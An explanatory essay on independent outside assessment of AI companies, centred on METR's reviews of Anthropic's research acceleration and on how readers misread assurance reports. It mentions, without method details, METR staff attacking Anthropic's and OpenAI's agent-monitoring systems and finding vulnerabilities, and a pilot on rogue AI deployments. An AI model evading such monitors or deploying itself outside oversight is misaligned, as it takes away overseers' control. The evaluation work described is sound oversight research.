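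By Anthropic's own test, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team passes the financial part. Whether it passes the operational part is less clear, because its six members work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

### Whether METR is a meaningful check

Some critics conclude that an assessor in this position cannot hold a company to account. A reader who commented on METR's pilot report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR described the pilot in similar terms, writing that it "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Years earlier, METR had also said that its informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude should not be regarded as audits.

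The criticism is right that METR has little power over AI companies. METR cannot stop a release, fine a company or force it to fix anything. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little except protest publicly.

METR's work still makes a difference. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including that the company's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that its models may have passed a warning threshold. Without METR, the public would not know that Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was so close to 2. METR is a good source of information for people who have power over AI companies, but it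 is a poor substitute for those people.

Anthropic compared its new arrangement with the resident examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks. The comparison works for access, because both groups sit inside the company and see things that outsiders can't. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its behaviour. METR has the advantage of being able to publish, whereas bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. Legal powers also don't guarantee that supervision will work, since Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervisors who had them.

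Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face was itself in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Her point about repeatable tests matters for the November assessment because a second team could not reproduce its main judgement from the public version.

### What laws and pledges require

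The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. According to Brundage and colleagues, this applies only as far as a company can find qualified assessors, which could be a large exception while there are so few. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

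The American state laws are weaker on this point. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act also mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Brundage and colleagues found that both laws covered only some of the risks from misuse and unintended behaviour, and left out social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The EU code covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security in full, and social harms in part.

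Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026. By Anthropic's account, they promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording doesn't specify how much the evaluators may see or who decides what they publish. A company could keep the promise by allowing a review of a single document, with the right to veto the review, or by giving evaluators eleven weeks of access to its internal data.

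## How readers misread assurance reports

Readers may conclude more from an assurance report than the assessor did, even when the assessor can see everything and publish freely. Accountants have worried about this for fifty years, and researchers have run experiments on how investors read these reports.

### The expectation gap

According to ACCA, a global accountants' body, the term "expectation gap" goes back to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. Liggio used it to describe the difference between the performance accountants expect of themselves and the performance readers of accounts expect of them.

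Researchers later divided the gap by cause. Some readers expect things that no auditor could reasonably do, as did investors who took Silicon Valley Bank's clean opinion as a sign that the bank was safe. Other readers expect work that an auditor could reasonably do but that the standards don't require. In other cases, the standards require the work but the auditor fails to do it, as BF Borgers did.

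A customer who thinks an evaluation guarantees that a model is safe expects too much, and that misreading is the customer's fault. But customers can reasonably expect to learn how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, even though many reports leave this out.

### Experiments on investors

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Participants read about a fictional electronics company under pressure to use less fresh water, then saw its claim that it had beaten its water target, along with an assurance report. Some got a limited-assurance report, which described the work as a review "substantially less in scope than an examination". The others got a reasonable-assurance report with an opinion. Participants then rated how confident they were that the company's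 information was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

Both groups were less confident with limited assurance, but the auditors' confidence fell further. The researchers also varied whether the company had written its report for investors or for a wider audience. Their test statistics imply roughly these drops in confidence, measured in standard deviations:

| Company's report written for | Auditors | Investors |
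|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A wider audience | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With reasonable assurance, investors and auditors were about equally confident. With limited assurance, investors were significantly more confident than auditors (p = 0.04).

Before giving their ratings, the investors had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly, and anyone who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. So they knew they were looking at limited assurance, but they still marked it down less than the auditors did. People who skim a report would probably do worse.

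The evidence is fairly modest, though. The test of whether the gap was larger for limited assurance gave p = 0.042, but it was one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The study also used the auditors' confidence as a benchmark, but the auditors may be too sceptical of limited assurance, and the study didn't compare either group's confidence with how often such reports turn out to be wrong. KPMG helped fund the research, and accounting firms would earn more if companies bought reasonable assurance.

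If the result is right, it affects most assured sustainability reports. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures showing that 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability reports for 2023 had at least part of them assured. Fewer than 10% of reporting companies in the wider Russell 1000 index chose reasonable assurance.

Earlier experiments mostly agree that readers trust reasonable assurance more than limited assurance. But ordinary investors may fail to tell the two levels apart in a report that combines them, and slight changes in wording can even make limited assurance look like the stronger kind. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, notes that accountants do issue these combined, or "hybrid", reports.

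In an experiment with 153 non-expert readers of environmental reports, people found bad news more believable than good news when nobody had checked the report. Limited assurance and reasonable assurance each removed the difference. A company with good news may therefore get much of the benefit of assurance from the limited kind, which is cheaper.

These experiments don't settle whether the double negative itself confuses people. In the water experiment, for example, the limited-assurance report differed from the other in its name, its warning and its conclusion, so any of these could have lowered confidence.

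Longer explanations have helped readers less than hoped. In the 1980s, accountants and private shareholders disagreed about what "true and fair view" meant. Bhaskar and colleagues cite later research in which auditors and investors had come to agree on the wording but still disagreed about how much work an auditor should do before signing. Explaining the wording better would not resolve that disagreement. Familiarity may help more, since recent research suggests that the gap between auditors and investors is shrinking for ordinary financial audits.

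### Whether the results apply to AI

All of these people were reading about company accounts, water or pollution. Readers of AI reports probably make the same kind of mistake, perhaps more often, because the subject is newer and assessors don't share a standard vocabulary. But METR usually explains its doubts in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to follow than "nothing has come to our attention".

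The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues could fairly use auditors, who averaged almost nine years' experience, as a benchmark for how much confidence a report deserved. AI assessors have a much shorter record and disagree about what some tests show. The most encouraging result was that the gap disappeared with reasonable assurance, but this is of little help for claims on which nobody can yet give that level of assurance.

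A company or regulator could test this cheaply by giving one group of customers an assessor's report on a model, giving another group the company's announcement of that report, and asking both groups what the assessor concluded.

### Five common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably to treat a failure to find a problem as evidence that none exists. In March 2026, METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, but did not accept that Anthropic would have found such goals if the model had them. Someone who read only the first half of that conclusion could easily have thought METR had cleared the model. The opposite mistake is to dismiss every such finding, even when the search would very probably have found a problem if there were one.

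Readers also stretch a finding about one version, date or use to cover the whole company. The hiring-software company HireVue provided an early AI example in January 2021, when it publicised an outside audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's announcement gave the impression that its assessments in general had done well on fairness and bias. But the audit had covered one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who had read the audit, objected that it left out the products that had attracted the most criticism, including those that analysed applicants' faces. (HireVue said at the same time that it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments.)

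Readers can also overlook the date a finding applies to. On 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July, was low. Anthropic had since released newer models. If Anthropic really was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months. A reader who shortened the finding to "METR says Anthropic's models are low-risk" would have left out the date, its most important limit.

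Readers can also rely on a respected assessor's name instead of the finding. "METR reviewed it" is true of both the October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues based on a single document, and the November assessment, which took eleven weeks. Tether's customers likewise had KPMG's name but could not read the opinion. In AI, readers often know little about the assessor beyond the name. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave details of the assessors' expertise and only three described their background.

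Taking part in an assessment is also different from passing it. Any of the four companies in METR's pilot on rogue deployments could truthfully advertise that it took part, and a customer might take this as a seal of approval. But METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible at these companies. Taking part earns the companies credit for their openness, but not for the safety of their systems.

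The last mistake is to read a company's summary as if it were the assessor's report. Binance's publicity about its reserves and HireVue's announcement both encouraged this. Journalists' summaries can cause the same problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding was about *well-specified tasks*, meaning those with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) covered the same assessment in only a few paragraphs but still included this limit, the range of estimates and the redactions.

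### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A sentence that is arguably true can still mislead a careful reader. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web reported this as "not yet twice as fast".

Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, but a reader who had only the public sentence could reasonably have guessed 1.2 or 1.5. If they thought every value between 1 and 2 was equally likely, they would have expected 1.5 on average, about half the acceleration that Anthropic estimated.

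The public wording was also more definite than the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought it might already have passed 2, so the company thought its public statement was probably true but might be false. Leaving that doubt out of the public version was a serious omission, because 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.

Anthropic might reply that precise figures would help its competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, made this argument about the redactions in METR's later assessment, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is a fair reason to withhold details of how Anthropic sped up its research, but a weak reason to withhold a rounded estimate, which would tell a competitor very little about how to catch up.

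Anthropic also published a number soon afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. In August the company could have written "our best estimate is just under 2, and it may be higher", which would have been about as short and far more informative.

### Who is responsible for a misreading

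If a careful reader who saw only the issuer's sentence would still get the wrong idea, most of the fault lies with the issuer.

Anthropic's sentence about the factor of 2 fails this test, because even a careful reader could not have told how close the estimate was. HireVue's announcement also fails, because readers would have needed the audit itself to learn how narrow the audit was. METR passes in the case of the Scripps News summary, because METR had included the limit and the journalists left it out. A customer who sees that a company "participated" in a pilot and assumes it passed is mostly responsible for the mistake, unless the company puts the word beside a logo and a list of safety awards.

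Companies can also invite misreadings by choosing which claims to have assured. Suppose an AI company hires an assessor to check its energy use and the location of its servers, then puts "independently assured" on the cover of a report that is mostly about safety. The cover would mislead readers even if the assessor's statement were accurate. In *Too Good To Be True*, Baier, Göttsche and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of assured topics and the way a company communicates that choice affect credibility, out of concern that misleading communication could discredit honest assurance.

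The obvious remedy is to mark what the assessor checked. CFA Institute (2024) points to Coca-Cola's 2022 sustainability report, whose assurance statements have appendices listing the indicators covered and the criteria used. Some of the criteria come from the company's own manuals, and CFA Institute encourages investors to check whether those seem reasonable. In a system card, an AI company could likewise mark each claim that an outsider had checked and name the assessor.

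Assessors can protect themselves from being misread by putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the finding, where it is harder to cut. "Model M failed all 60 attempts under Protocol 3" is safer than "Model M failed all 60 attempts" followed by a page of caveats. They could also contractually require the company to link to the full report whenever it mentions the result. This wouldn't stop a journalist from dropping a limit, but it would let readers find it.

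### Eight questions to ask of an AI assessment

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is a good document to practise on, because it is careful, important and easy to read too much into.

1. **Is this the assessor's own report?** A reader who starts with the news coverage should follow the link to METR's page. METR describes the redactions there, before the executive summary.

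2. **What exactly is the claim?** METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This is different from how much faster each researcher works. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put that figure at about 12 times, on average.

Both figures could be right. Cotra points out that progress also depends on computing power, so doubling the pace of progress through better methods alone would require finding those methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that the figure is now about 10. The calculation is rough, but it shows why anyone quoting "2 times" or "12 times" should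 say what has sped up.

3. **What is the yardstick?** The main public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, and the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well.

4. **What did the assessor see and do?** METR relied on internal records and interviews. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. The assessment is therefore much better evidence about what Anthropic's data show than about how the newest models behave.

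5. **Which dates and models does it cover?** METR's access ended on 29 October 2026. The estimate describes the year up to then, and the pace could have changed since.

6. **How sure is the assessor of each part?** METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure of the factor of 2, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous about the main estimate. The confidence interval for the index is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include.

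7. **What is missing, and who removed it?** Anthropic chose the redactions, and METR disclosed where they mattered. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

8. **Would readers have heard if the answer had been different?** Probably. METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. It is harder to be sure about the redacted evidence, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check whether it points the same way.

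A legislator who has worked through these questions can reasonably rely on the finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models faster than before, and that AI is probably a large part of the reason. They should treat "twice as fast" as a best guess within a wide range, and should not cite the assessment as evidence that Anthropic's models are safe or dangerous, or assume that other AI companies have sped up by the same amount.
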